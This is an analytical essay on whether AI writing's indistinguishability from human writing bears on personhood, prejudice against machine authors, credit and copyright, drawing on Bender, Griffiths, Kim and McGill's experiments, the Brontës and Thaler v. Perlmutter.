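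Dawkins's reasoning has another weakness. A groan is evidence of pain because people who feel fine seldom groan, but a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has feelings. If Dawkins is wrong about Claude, he has overrated the evidence, but he may still have as high an idea of a person as Bender does.

Weakening its conclusion can repair the argument. Anyone who infers from "readers can't tell these works apart" that "their makers are alike" needs a premise connecting the two. They can hold that being a person is only a matter of producing the right output, which does reduce the person. Or they can hold that the output is good evidence of everything else about a person, but then they have to explain why this is true of output from a system that developers trained to resemble people. Tohar and colleagues offered neither premise when they wrote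 that their model's poems about mothers and couples narrow the difference between humans and machines.

### "How do I know that you're not a stochastic parrot?"

The obvious objection is that we know other people largely through what they say and do. Bender often meets a hostile form of this objection. After she and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", people began asking her how they could know that she was not one herself. Bender (2024) answers in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* that she refuses to talk with anyone who does not accept her humanity "as a basic axiom of the conversation". She writes that the question first led her to think about dehumanization across AI.

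Bender (2024) gives her reason in a talk from the same year, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*. She points out that the people who ask surely perceive their own agency when they speak, yet their question casts doubt on hers. That is a fair complaint about a questioner who makes an exception for himself. Bender is also entitled to decline a conversation that opens with an insult.

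But not everyone who asks is making such an exception. When Turing raised the problem of other minds against Jefferson, he didn't doubt that Jefferson thought. He wanted to know what Jefferson's confidence that other people think rested on and whether it might extend to a machine, and refusing to discuss the matter doesn't answer that question.

Bender's own account of reading supplies part of an answer. When people interpret a text, she says, they imagine the mind of whoever wrote it. For most of history this habit was reliable, because only people wrote paragraphs. Readers also had evidence beyond the paragraph itself, since they knew that its author had been born, had learned to talk from other people and had a body that could be cold. We know the same things about Bender, so we have far more evidence about her mind than her sentences. If we learn that a paragraph came from a language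 model, we lose much of that evidence, even if every word is the same. This does not prove that the model lacks consciousness because, as Häggström argued against Dawkins's critics, nobody knows which similarities between human beings matter for consciousness.

### Rao's acceptance

Some people foresee the conclusion and welcome it. In *Text is All You Need*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2023) responds to early conversations with "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that struck some users as moody or hurt. He defines personhood as what it takes for something to get another person to treat it as human, without irony, and to feel treated as human in return. In short, it is the capacity "to see and be seen". He admits the definition is circular, but thinks it works as long as everyone agrees on one person to start from.

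The words "without irony" exclude Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character talks to in the film *Cast Away*, because a castaway who talks to a ball knows he is pretending and could stop, while some of Sydney's users apparently could not stop. Since Sydney ran only on statistics drawn from text, Rao concludes that text is enough to make a person and that personhood is simpler than we thought. He argues that people must either go on treating personhood as precious and extend it to chatbots, or decide that it was never special. He chooses the second option and says it does not trouble him.

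Rao supports his view with his experience as a blogger. He first got to know many people as strings of text, and when he met them, his impression of them usually proved right. But he already knew they were human, so the meetings confirmed only what sort of people they were. They could not show that a reader can tell from text alone whether there is a person behind it.

Rao's conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because he says that personhood, as he defines it, is only part of being. He thinks text leaves out "the irreducible individual subjective" and the capacity to doubt, which requires contact with a world beyond language. The ethical sense of "person" concerns an inner life and a point of view, and Rao does not say that a chatbot has these or that they are banal. He and Bender disagree more about which part of a human being "person" should refer to than about what human beings are.

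The choice of word still matters, because on Rao's definition, whether someone is a person depends on how others respond to them. A hermit whom everyone has forgotten would be a doubtful case, and so would an enslaved woman if everyone around her refused to see her as one of themselves. In the ethical sense, such people are persons whom others have wronged. That is a strong reason to keep the word for the inner life and find another for what Sydney could do.

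### Whose standard, and which humans

Lanier's worry about lowered standards can be partly tested. If the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games had come to accept almost anything as human, they would often have picked the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, but they seldom did. They also had to choose which of two witnesses was human, and a standard low enough for both to pass would not favour the machine. So lowered standards are a poor explanation of GPT-4.5's success.

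People can also close the gap between human and AI writing by taking up the habits of AI prose. The pupils Lanier describes, who are drilled to satisfy an algorithm, are an example.

The comparison can also demean particular people, depending on what counts as human. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports on what people who build humanlike AI think about ethics and neurodivergence. These builders often associated robots with behaviour that autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text. If a designer makes a bot "more human" by removing such behaviour, the design implies that people who behave that way are less human. The harm in this example comes from a narrow idea of which outputs are human, rather than from reducing persons to their outputs.

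Bender sees something similar in a 2021 blog post by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which likened language models to Deafblind people. Agüera y Arcas cited Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for developing concepts, so a model might develop them too. Bender objects that this likens people to something "patently not human", specifically because of their disability. The analogy is poor, since Keller had touch, a body and a teacher who spelled words into her hand. But Bender's objection holds only if the claim about makers is false. If models had inner lives, the comparison would not be an insult, so Bender can't use the insult to prove that they have none.

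### Does seeing AI as human make people treat humans worse?

The argument's validity is a separate question from how the comparison affects people who hear it. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five preregistered experiments on this effect with online participants. They proposed that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine start to place machines and humans in one category. In their account, people still credit the machine with less mind than a human, so their judgment of humans moves towards their judgment of the machine.

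In each experiment, some participants saw or read about an AI with social and emotional abilities, and others saw or read about one without them. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Experiment | People | AI with emotional abilities, and comparison | Average result, in the same order | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Robot dancing; same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers: 3.04; 2.64 (out of 7) | 0.38 |
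| 2 | 451 in four groups | Same videos, robot with ordinary senses | Dehumanization of people: 3.32; 2.99 (out of 7) | 0.32 |
| 3 | 651 in three groups | Therapy program; survey-analysis program | Dehumanization of people: 3.12; 2.86 (out of 7) | 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | Article praising AI's grasp of emotion; article on its limits | Humanness of a random stranger: 77.8; 83.4 (out of 100) | 0.27 |
| 5 | 331 | Assistant that adapts its tone; assistant that writes summaries | Humanness of a human operator: 83.7; 88.3 (out of 100) | 0.23 |

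The harsh treatment in the first experiment was to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsules and track their movements with wristbands. The dehumanization score came from eight statements, including one that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

These effects are small. With a d of 0.3, a randomly chosen member of the first group would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the second about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Participants also still rated humans far above machines. In the fourth experiment, those who had read the flattering article placed AI at 41 on the scale and a stranger at 78.

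Kim and McGill found differences in behaviour too. After reading about working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of those who had seen the flattering article chose an Amazon gift card over one from Costco, compared with 52% of the others. In the fifth experiment, 37% gave up a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer-service staff when the assistant could handle emotions, compared with 50% when it could not. But these participants may have thought that staff would need less support once software was calming angry customers.

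Another weakness of the fourth experiment is that the article less flattering to AI also praised humans, saying that AI lacks "the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect with people. The groups may have differed because this praise raised one group's opinion of strangers, not because the other article lowered the other group's. The third experiment is better evidence because the survey-analysis program gave a neutral comparison. People who read about another program in that experiment, which made expert medical diagnoses but had no emotional ability, did not dehumanize others more than the comparison group did.

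In the second experiment, the effect reversed when the description added that the robot could see X-rays and infrared. People who watched this robot dance dehumanized others less than those who watched it do parkour (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill argue that the strange senses led people to contrast the robot with humans instead of placing it in the same group.

Kim and McGill's results give some support to Baria and Cross's idea that raising the machine can lower the human. They do not support the argument's fourth step, that someone must think less of persons before likening a machine to them. The participants first saw a humanlike machine and then thought slightly less of persons. Nor did they believe that the machine was a person. On average, they rated even the therapy program's capacity to feel at 2.1 out of 7. A bad effect on people's behavior would not make the claim about makers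 false, because true beliefs can have such effects too.

Other research adds little so far. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who tended to see human qualities in objects also tended to deny them to other people. This correlation could have a common cause, such as loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that lonely people see more mind in AI, and lonely people might also think less well of others. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that the supposed consequences of humanlike design are not universal, but it measured users' trust and engagement, not their view of other people.

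Kim and McGill's main experiments did not test what happens when people cannot tell AI work from human work, and did not have people read poems or stories. Kim and McGill also deliberately left out robots that look almost human. They suggest that such robots might threaten people's sense of being special and lead them to see more humanity in one another, so the effect could shrink or reverse when the resemblance is closest. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute are studying whether language models change how people see, help and harm others, in a project due to finish in December 2026.

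## The argument that discounting machine writing is prejudice

Bender objects to people who put a machine's words in the same class as a person's, while the theologian Paul Griffiths objects to people who dismiss the machine's words without reading them. In *Ghosts and Dolls*, a 2025 essay in *The Lamp*, Griffiths compares such people to nineteenth-century readers who looked down on novels because women had written them.

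Griffiths begins with readers for whom a text's attribution is enough to "taint" it. They condemn whatever a certain kind of writer produces because of something they know, or think they know, about that kind of writer. He calls this prejudice in the strict sense of prejudgement, because it isn't based on reading what those writers have written. Many people now take this attitude to AI writing, and he thinks the analogy with women writers is "formally exact". Anyone who defends the attitude must therefore say what about machines spoils their work. Griffiths considers and rejects the likely answers, and concludes that readers can find out what machine writing is like only by reading it.

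Griffiths uses "writing" to mean arranging words into a legible text, which implies nothing about a mind. Leack, in *Is AI really 'writing'?*, uses the word for something that comes from thought and experience and tries to move people. His example is the Akkadian priestess Enheduanna, who wrote a poem begging a goddess to restore her to her temple. He proposes a different verb for AI's output, "generwrite", which he got from ChatGPT after much prompting. Griffiths could accept the new verb and still ask what is wrong with a generwritten poem.

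### How readers treated the Brontës

Griffiths writes that the Brontë sisters and Mary Ann Evans, who published as George Eliot, used male names because readers would otherwise have ignored or ridiculed them. According to Charlotte Brontë's *Biographical Notice of Ellis and Acton Bell* (1850), however, the sisters chose Currer, Ellis and Acton because the names were ambiguous, and had scruples about "positively masculine" ones. But they did have "a vague impression that authoresses are liable to be looked on with prejudice".

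Women could publish under their own names. Dumbill (2020), in *Why it's not empowering to abandon the male pseudonyms used by female writers*, writes that eleven of the period's fifteen most prolific authors were women, and that in the 1860s and 1870s men took female pen names more often than women took male ones. Easley (2015), in *Making a debut*, nevertheless describes a male-dominated market in which women struggled to succeed. Eliot is a weaker example for Griffiths than Brontë because the public learned who she was in about 1859, and she still used the name for *Middlemarch* more than a decade later. She had written that a pen name offered the advantages of reputation without its "disagreeables" (quoted in the National Library of Scotland's *George Eliot and the disagreeables of reputation*).

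Brontë's trouble came largely from people who had read her. Elizabeth Rigby reviewed *Jane Eyre* in the *Quarterly Review* in December 1848, found "genuine power" in it along with "horrid taste", and argued that a man had written it. A lady friend had told her that no woman would truss game and garnish dessert dishes with the same hands, or hurry on "a frock" when woken at night. Rigby added that if the author was a woman, she must have "long forfeited the society of her own sex". The writer Harriet Martineau came to the opposite conclusion from another domestic detail. The Conversation's *The name game* quotes her view that only "a woman or an upholsterer" could have written a passage about sewing on brass rings. Brontë responded to Rigby's review, "I am afraid he is no gentleman", mistaking the anonymous reviewer for a man.

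In November 1849 Brontë wrote to the critic G. H. Lewes, who was about to review her next novel, *Shirley*. "I wish you did not think me a woman," she told him, because he would keep judging her by what he thought becoming in a woman. Elizabeth Gaskell, who includes the letter in *The Life of Charlotte Brontë*, adds that Brontë especially disliked the lower standard critics applied to women's fiction, and that gallant praise mortified her more than blame.

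Brontë feared a double standard, which readers can apply even after reading a work carefully. Griffiths's definition misses this because it emphasizes judging work unread. But the double standard strengthens his analogy, because the labelling experiments behind the human premium found something similar with AI.

Smith reports that the novelist Catherine Nichols ran a comparable test on literary agents. Nichols sent a sample of her novel to 50 agents under her own name, and two asked for the manuscript. When she sent the same material as "George Leyer", 17 out of 50 asked for it. The gap is far too large to be chance, though it concerns only one manuscript. Smith suggests the agents may have been responding to a market that neglects women's books. The Australian poet Gwen Harwood had a similar experience with poems she submitted as Walter Lehmann. According to The Conversation's *Reclaim Her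 Name* (2020), she took revenge in 1961 by sending a magazine two Lehmann sonnets with abuse hidden in code.

Gaskell records that Brontë thought *Shirley* showed fewer traces of a woman's pen than *Jane Eyre*, and that the first reviewers identified the author as a woman anyway. Being right about this did not make it fair to judge her by a lower standard, and the same is true for readers who correctly identify a model's story.

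### Do machines only copy?

One objection to Griffiths is that a machine doesn't compose at all and resembles a puppet, because people write its code and give it prompts. He replies that the coders can't predict or fully explain what the system will produce. He adds that human writers also get their language from others, follow grammar they didn't invent, and respond to outside prompts.

His point about unpredictability is weak, since dice are unpredictable too. His comparison with human writers is stronger, because it shows that building on other people's words can't by itself disqualify a text. The charge of imitation also has a bad history. In *Large Language Models*, Kesting notes an old notion that colonized people, like animals and machines, merely imitated "correct" language. Critics called Phillis Wheatley an imitator too. That history is a reason to examine the charge carefully,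 but it can't show that the charge is false of machines.

### The argument from fluency

A more promising answer is that machines don't think while they compose. Griffiths replies that people often don't either. Greetings are ready-made, and so is much of what preachers, comedians, lecturers and spouses say. Words flow for a fluent speaker "like water running downhill in a deep, smooth channel", and stopping to deliberate would get in the way. He thinks much writing works this way too. If words count as real language only when thought accompanies them, most human language doesn't count either.

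Griffiths then considers an English speaker who isn't fluent in French but is writing a paragraph in it about hope. She changes *espoir* to *espérance* throughout, can't tell whether this is an improvement, and wonders whether to consult a dictionary. She is certainly thinking, and her thinking is separate from her words because she is stuck. A test that demands such thinking would rank her halting French above the prose she writes easily in English, a ranking he considers absurd.

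Rigby described *Jane Eyre* as fluent in this sense. She wrote that it "bears no impress of being written at all" and pours out from an instinct "unconscious" of its means. She did not think less of the prose for this, whether or not she was right about how Brontë worked.

The argument refutes the claim that good writing requires deliberation at the moment of composing. It is less convincing about how literature usually gets written, and literature is what Griffiths wants people to read. Small talk reveals little about how people write poems. Holyoak spent months on one short poem, and Jamir Nazir says he redrafted his prize-winning story several times. In *Think for Yourself*, the critic Chiasson (2026) calls thinking "the medium in which language is generated". *Outsourcing Our Epiphanies* quotes the English professor Christina Bieber Lake, who tells her students that "writing is hard because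 thinking is hard". Unlike the woman writing French, who has lost her fluency, a poet who rejects ten good words while looking for a better one is exercising judgment.

Still, a reader who learned that a favourite poem had come to its author all at once would have no reason to think it worse. To show that the lack of deliberation made the poem worse, a critic would have to point to a fault in the poem itself, not just to how it was written.

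### "What did you mean by that?"

Griffiths disputes the idea that thinking is a matter of being able to explain oneself afterwards. Speakers can usually say what they meant, but he points out that sometimes they can't, for instance after a playground chant or an endearment, and that anyone will run out of explanations if a three-year-old keeps asking. He mocks the idea that behind every sentence lies a "radiant jewel" of meaning that its author can look inside and describe. He thinks that in most cases what people mean is just what they say.

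This argument is too hasty, because an essayist who can defend a paragraph through five questions and fails at the sixth has shown much more than one who can't answer the first. A better reply for Griffiths is that the test doesn't exclude machines, since a chatbot will explain its haiku as readily as a poet will. Someone who objects that the explanation doesn't describe anything inside the chatbot has abandoned the test for a claim about the chatbot's inner life.

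Griffiths also considers whether fluency might get its meaning from the thought that went into acquiring it. For example, someone who writes easily about divine grace presumably once decided to study it. Griffiths accepts this for a few specialised skills, but says that most of what makes a person fluent, such as a native language and existing books, was there before the person could choose it.

Brandon Taylor of Mount Marty University criticizes this part of the essay in a letter to The Lamp. He points out that water runs smoothly down a channel only because a long and violent process cut it. Human fluency likewise rests on a lifetime of experience, which we ignore if we look only at how easily the words flow. Griffiths's answer about deliberate study doesn't refute this objection, because people don't choose most of what happens to them, and it still shapes their language.

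But a model's training also cuts a channel, so Taylor must hold that living is a different kind of preparation. That is very plausible as a claim about makers, but it bears on quality only if the difference shows in the words. The philosopher Dan Kaufman thinks it will, at least in philosophy. On Leiter Reports (2026), he argues that subjects such as beauty and obligation presume human feelings and perceptions, and asks how software could help a philosopher understand what it can't feel. Kaufman has named a feature, as Griffiths demands, but readers would have to judge from the philosophy itself whether that feature spoils it.

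### Is it enough that machines are not alive?

The last answer Griffiths considers is that thought belongs only to living, ensouled beings, whether or not they notice it in themselves. He compares this to phrenology, the nineteenth-century pseudoscience of skull shapes. Some phrenologists said that people with certain skulls couldn't compose music, even when they appeared to be doing so. He argues that ruling out silicon because it isn't flesh is the same kind of bare assertion.

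The comparison with prejudice is unfair to anyone who has a reason for discounting machine writing. Nobody knows whether being alive has anything to do with feeling, whereas skull shape turned out to be irrelevant to composing. A researcher might argue that feelings evolved to keep a body alive, and so would not arise in a system with no body to maintain. If that argument is right, it counts against the claim about makers, but it doesn't make the verse any worse.

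The writer Nicholas Carr's phrase "dead speech", from his blog Rough Type, sounds like the same complaint but has a different target. Carr borrows from Marx, who called capital dead labour, and describes human writing and art as the raw material from which AI systems make their products. Someone who agreed might boycott even a superb AI novel. Griffiths's list of prejudgements includes the beliefs that a kind of writer is tied to a noxious economic system or takes work from more deserving writers. These shouldn't be grouped with the belief that women write badly, because a boycott depends on facts about a company's conduct, which reading the novel won't reveal.

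### Wittgenstein's dolls and ghosts

The essay's title comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People sometimes say that animals don't talk because they lack the mental capacity. Wittgenstein preferred to say simply that they don't talk. He counted giving orders, asking questions and telling stories as part of human natural history, like walking, eating and playing. Griffiths takes this as advice to describe what speakers do, rather than assume hidden acts of thought and judge sentences by whether one lies behind them.

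Wittgenstein, discussing whether a machine can think, remarked that we use the word "think" only of human beings and what is like them, and also of dolls and probably of ghosts. "Think of the word 'think' as an instrument!" he added. Griffiths applies the remark to his car. When its cruise control slows it behind another vehicle, he says that the car has decided the gap is too small. The word "decided" comes naturally because the car brakes as he would, and he needs no theory of how either of them does it. He says he does not mean that the car thinks as he does.

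That denial limits what the passage can prove. The passage permits a way of talking about machines, but a person may talk that way about a doll while knowing that it feels nothing. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein himself called our talk of dolls in pain a secondary use of the concept of pain.

Taylor turns Wittgenstein against Griffiths more directly. He quotes the remark that people who share a language agree "in form of life", and says that language models share no form of life with us. *Response to John Cayley's 'Modelit'* reports a related argument by Cayley, a digital poet, that models work with text and have no data on "the human embodiment of language". This is the best objection to the essay on its own terms. If storytelling belongs with eating and walking, something that does neither is at most a marginal storyteller. But the objection concerns the machine's place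 in the practice. Readers share the form of life, and they can find a story good or bad whatever produced it.

### Defending machine writing without calling it indistinguishable

Griffiths says his conclusion is compatible with all AI writing being "trivial, crude, incoherent", and he doesn't claim that it is as good as human writing. He also expects people to be able to tell the two apart, because a writer's style comes from what the writer has read and lived among, and a model is formed very differently from any person. He compares reading a model's work to studying life that evolved on another planet, or to growing up on European music and then hearing a gamelan, an Indonesian percussion orchestra, for the first time. The listener may be delighted or bored, but will have heard something new.

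Griffiths's position is unusual because he wants readers to value machine writing partly for being detectably foreign, whereas Brontë hoped reviewers wouldn't detect that she was a woman. So far, there is better evidence that machine writing is different than that it is novel. The AI stories that researchers at Maryland and Google DeepMind examined stood out for tidy plots and over-explained themes. A model that developers train to resemble human writers, and then to please users, may never produce the unfamiliar work that its strange formation could make possible.

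### Women were always persons

Taylor's main objection is that the analogy fails. The women who took pseudonyms had feelings and interior lives that others refused to recognise, while AI systems, he writes, have "no interiority to suppress". If Griffiths needs machines to be like the women in this respect, he is assuming the claim about makers, but Taylor is assuming that the claim is false if he asserts the difference without argument.

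One commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) said that rejecting a paper because an AI wrote it is identity discrimination. Another replied that nobody can discriminate against something that isn't a person. Kenny Easwaran pointed out that to discriminate is just to tell things apart and treat them differently, as someone with a discriminating palate does with wine.

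When Nichols's agents ignored her, they may have misjudged a manuscript, and they may also have treated a woman unfairly. Easwaran's remark helps to separate the two. Only the unfairness requires a victim. A taster who judges a wine by its label may be mistaken, but hasn't wronged the wine. Griffiths can therefore accuse readers of misjudging machine writing without assuming anything about machines' inner lives. But the word "prejudice" gets its force from injustice of the kind the Brontës faced, and machines can't suffer that injustice unless they are persons.

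Even if machines can't suffer injustice, people can when their writing is mistaken for a machine's. Simbarashe Kundizeza had to defend a story that the AI detector Pangram had attributed to a machine. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky warns on Daily Nous that if journals require human authorship with no public way to verify it, acceptance will depend on whether editors already trust the writer's word, or on whether the writer knows what a particular group reads as human. The requirement would then put unknown writers at a disadvantage.

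### Reasons to care about origin

The Daily Nous discussion began with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that a text's origin is evidence of its quality. He argues that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of, while a person who merely approves a model's draft will leave imprecise words in it. Knowing that an expert wrote a text is therefore a reason to give it attention, even if a model could have produced the same text.

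This does bear on the claim about quality, but only as a guide to choosing what to read. Suppose one in five papers by philosophers is worth reading and one in twenty AI papers is. Someone with time for twenty papers will find four good ones on average by reading only the philosophers, and 2.5 by reading ten of each. If the figures come from experience of AI papers, reading only the philosophers isn't a prejudice by Griffiths's definition, which covers only judgments made without such experience. But the figures could go out of date with the next model, and they are little help in judging a paper that has already survived scrutiny. Dale Miller makes that last point in the comments, saying that once the journal *Ethics* has published a paper, its human origin matters much less as a sign of quality.

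The same reasoning would have been unfair to Brontë even if most novels by women had been bad, because she had a right to be judged on her own work. A paper that no person wrote has no author with that right.

Other readers choose what to read for reasons besides quality. In The Lamp's *Correspondence*, Joshua Dill says he has small children, a day job and an unread copy of Dante's *Purgatorio* by his bed. He points out that nobody minds if someone resolves to read only women novelists for a year. Part of what he wants from Dante is to meet the person behind the text. Griffiths replies that he has no quarrel with such preferences, and that he himself doesn't watch American football but has no theory "that makes it not a game". He objects to the claim that a kind of writer can't in principle produce anything worth reading.

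He concedes more than his tone suggests. A reader who wants company, or testimony about frost on a real morning, has a reason to prefer human writing that would remain however much a model's prose improved. Neither wish involves the claim about quality, and only the wish for company depends on the claim about makers.

The editor Daniel Kodsi holds that it matters whether writing is true or useful, not who first generated the sentences. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* replies that academics publish to expose their results to correction. When a paper contains a mistake, somebody's methods need to change, and colleagues need an author who understands the reasoning well enough to respond. On this view, it matters who composed the sentences even if they are all true.

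## What indistinguishability settles about AI authorship

A person can answer for sentences they did not compose. In 2026 Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, confronted the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television over his use of AI in writing his autobiography, and concluded that he had not written the book himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only source. Both may be right, since Stampe was talking about who produced the book and Bjerre about who answers for it.

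People ask at least five questions about a work: how good it is, who or what produced it, who deserves credit for it, who answers for it, and who owns it. The last four often have different answers. *Assisted Authorship*, by garethsprice, recounts that the ghostwriter J. R. Moehringer wrote every word of the tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open* and turned down co-author credit. Moehringer later yelled "Say my name!" at the television when he saw Agassi accept praise for the book on a talk show.

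### One story with two histories

Suppose a writer called Ana enters a competition with a 3,000-word story about a ferry pilot. In one case, she wrote it herself over two months. In the other, she typed a forty-word prompt, a model returned the story, and she changed the title and about thirty words. The final text is identical in both cases.

| Question | Written by hand | Generated and lightly edited | Evidence needed |
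|---|---|---|---|
| How good is it? | Equally good | Equally good | The text, and a standard for judging it |
| Who or what produced it? | Ana | Mostly the model, from Ana's prompt | Drafts, file histories, the record of prompts |
| Who deserves credit? | Ana | Ana for the idea and the edits, others for the rest | The same records, and a view about what earns credit |
| Who answers for it? | Ana | Ana | Her name on the entry, and the terms she accepted |
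| Who owns it? | Ana | In the US, probably nobody, apart from any creative edits | The same records, and the country's law |

A blind reading can settle only how good the wording is. Judges who know the model's habits might also guess who produced the story, but they would have to make the same guess in both cases.

Ana is responsible for the story whether she wrote it or prompted a model to write it, because she chose to put her name on it. If a real ferry pilot recognises himself in the story and sues, she can't shift responsibility to the model. But she may be less able to explain the story if she prompted it. She could say what she had in mind when the pilot turns back if she had written that scene herself, but if the model wrote it, she can only interpret it as any other reader would.

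Credit is harder to settle, because people can agree on every fact about how a text was produced and still disagree about who deserves credit for it. Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026) is a letter that its writer dictated to an AI system, which turned the rambling speech into structured prose. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the writer explains. Readers will give the writer nearly all the credit if they value ideas, but much less if they value sentences.

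### Copyright requires a human author

Courts have given their firmest answers about ownership. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture generated by a program he had built, the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

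The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". Judge Patricia Millett inferred the meaning from the rest of the Act, including its rule that the length of copyright is measured from the author's death. She concluded that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*). Since she was interpreting a statute, she did not have to decide whether a machine can be creative or have an inner life. The court also did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. It did not consider Thaler's claim that he was the author himself, because he had waived that argument before the Copyright Office.

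US law can treat a company as the author of what its employees make, and Thaler argued that this "work made for hire" rule covered the machine's picture. According to Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act*, the court rejected this argument too, because works made for hire also need a human author. So a legal author need not be a person in the ethical sense, but a human being must have created the work.

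Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked the Supreme Court whether AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can be copyrighted (Abbott, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Court declined to hear the case (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). This leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse it, so another appeals court could still disagree.

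The picture's appearance made no difference. The Office had relied on Thaler's own statement that AI created it "without any creative contribution from a human actor". A painter who happened to produce an identical picture would own the copyright in hers. If Thaler had named himself as the author and not mentioned the AI, the picture alone would not have revealed that he had used it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because the ruling does not stop people from protecting works they make with AI, so long as they name a human author.

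However, a name on the form is not enough if the applicant admits to having only typed a prompt. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office took the position that AI output is protected only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with "current generally available technology", prompts alone do not give users enough control.

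The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe and a stray human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

Ana's forty-word prompt might specify the ferry, the pilot and the storm, but it leaves almost every sentence to the model. If she had pasted in four pages of her own and asked for a continuation, she would keep the copyright in whatever remained recognisable from those pages. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that a writer who uses AI only as an aid to her own writing loses no copyright protection.

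Many writers will fall between these cases. In Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit*, a commentator, Ghosh, asks about the user's share of an AI output, "How do you determine it, and who determines it?" The finished text doesn't contain the answer to either question.

### Originality as the mark of a personality

In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* that copyright could protect circus posters. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that even a modest grade of art contains "something irreducible, which is one man's alone". On this view, originality is the mark that a personality leaves on a work, which could explain why the law would care who made it.

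*Recovering Personality in Copyright's Originality Inquiry*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that *Bleistein* also helped lead courts to abandon the idea. Holmes then stressed the posters' commercial value, and later courts required only independent creation and "a modicum of creativity". In principle, AI output could meet that standard. The note proposes bringing personality back, so that originality "assumes personhood". Courts already assume something similar about authorship, and have refused copyright for a book supposedly dictated by celestial beings and for a photograph a monkey took of itself.

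The idea of personality gives a reason for protecting human work, but it is unclear how a judge would look for personality. If it is a quality of the wording, a model fine-tuned on one novelist's books might supply it. If it depends on where the wording came from, the Nagano poet's haiku has it and GPT-5's identical one may not. A judge would then need the same records as under the present rule.

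The idea also takes the claim about makers for granted. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* criticizes the trial court in Thaler's case for this, because the court wrote that a work needs an originator with the capacity for creative labour. It calls this the "automatoner" view that only humans truly create and machines slavishly follow their programmers. The objection has less force against the appeals court, which relied on the statute.

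Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article in which So Yeon Kim of Berkeley's law school defends human authorship with John Locke's theory of authors' rights. Locke held that people come to own things by working on them. By that standard, an afternoon of prompting gives Ana very little claim to the result, but someone who spent a year guiding a model as it wrote a novel might have a serious one.

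Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988, by contrast, gives copyright to works that a computer generates without any human author. It treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts fifty years from the year the work was made, and does not include an author's usual rights to be named and to object to distortion. In Britain, the Ana who used a prompt might therefore own the whole story, although the company behind the model could argue that it made the arrangements. The Act assigns ownership without assuming that she expressed her personality, or that the model has one. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule.

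In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result by keeping the idea that a work expresses its author's personality. It ruled that a man who had generated a picture with Stable Diffusion was its author because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The same picture can therefore have a copyright owner in China but not in the United States.

### Credit for AI mathematics

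Correctness is one important part of what makes a mathematical work good, and people can check it without knowing anything about the work's maker. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer language for proofs, a program can check every step, and the result is the same whether a professor or a model wrote it. But correctness doesn't settle who deserves credit, so the disputes of 2026 were not resolved quickly.

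In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, that 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then published his account of the days before the announcement. He wrote that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had proposed that Buckmaster write up the result as its sole author and exclude Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He also asked whether private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had shaped the proof. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research.

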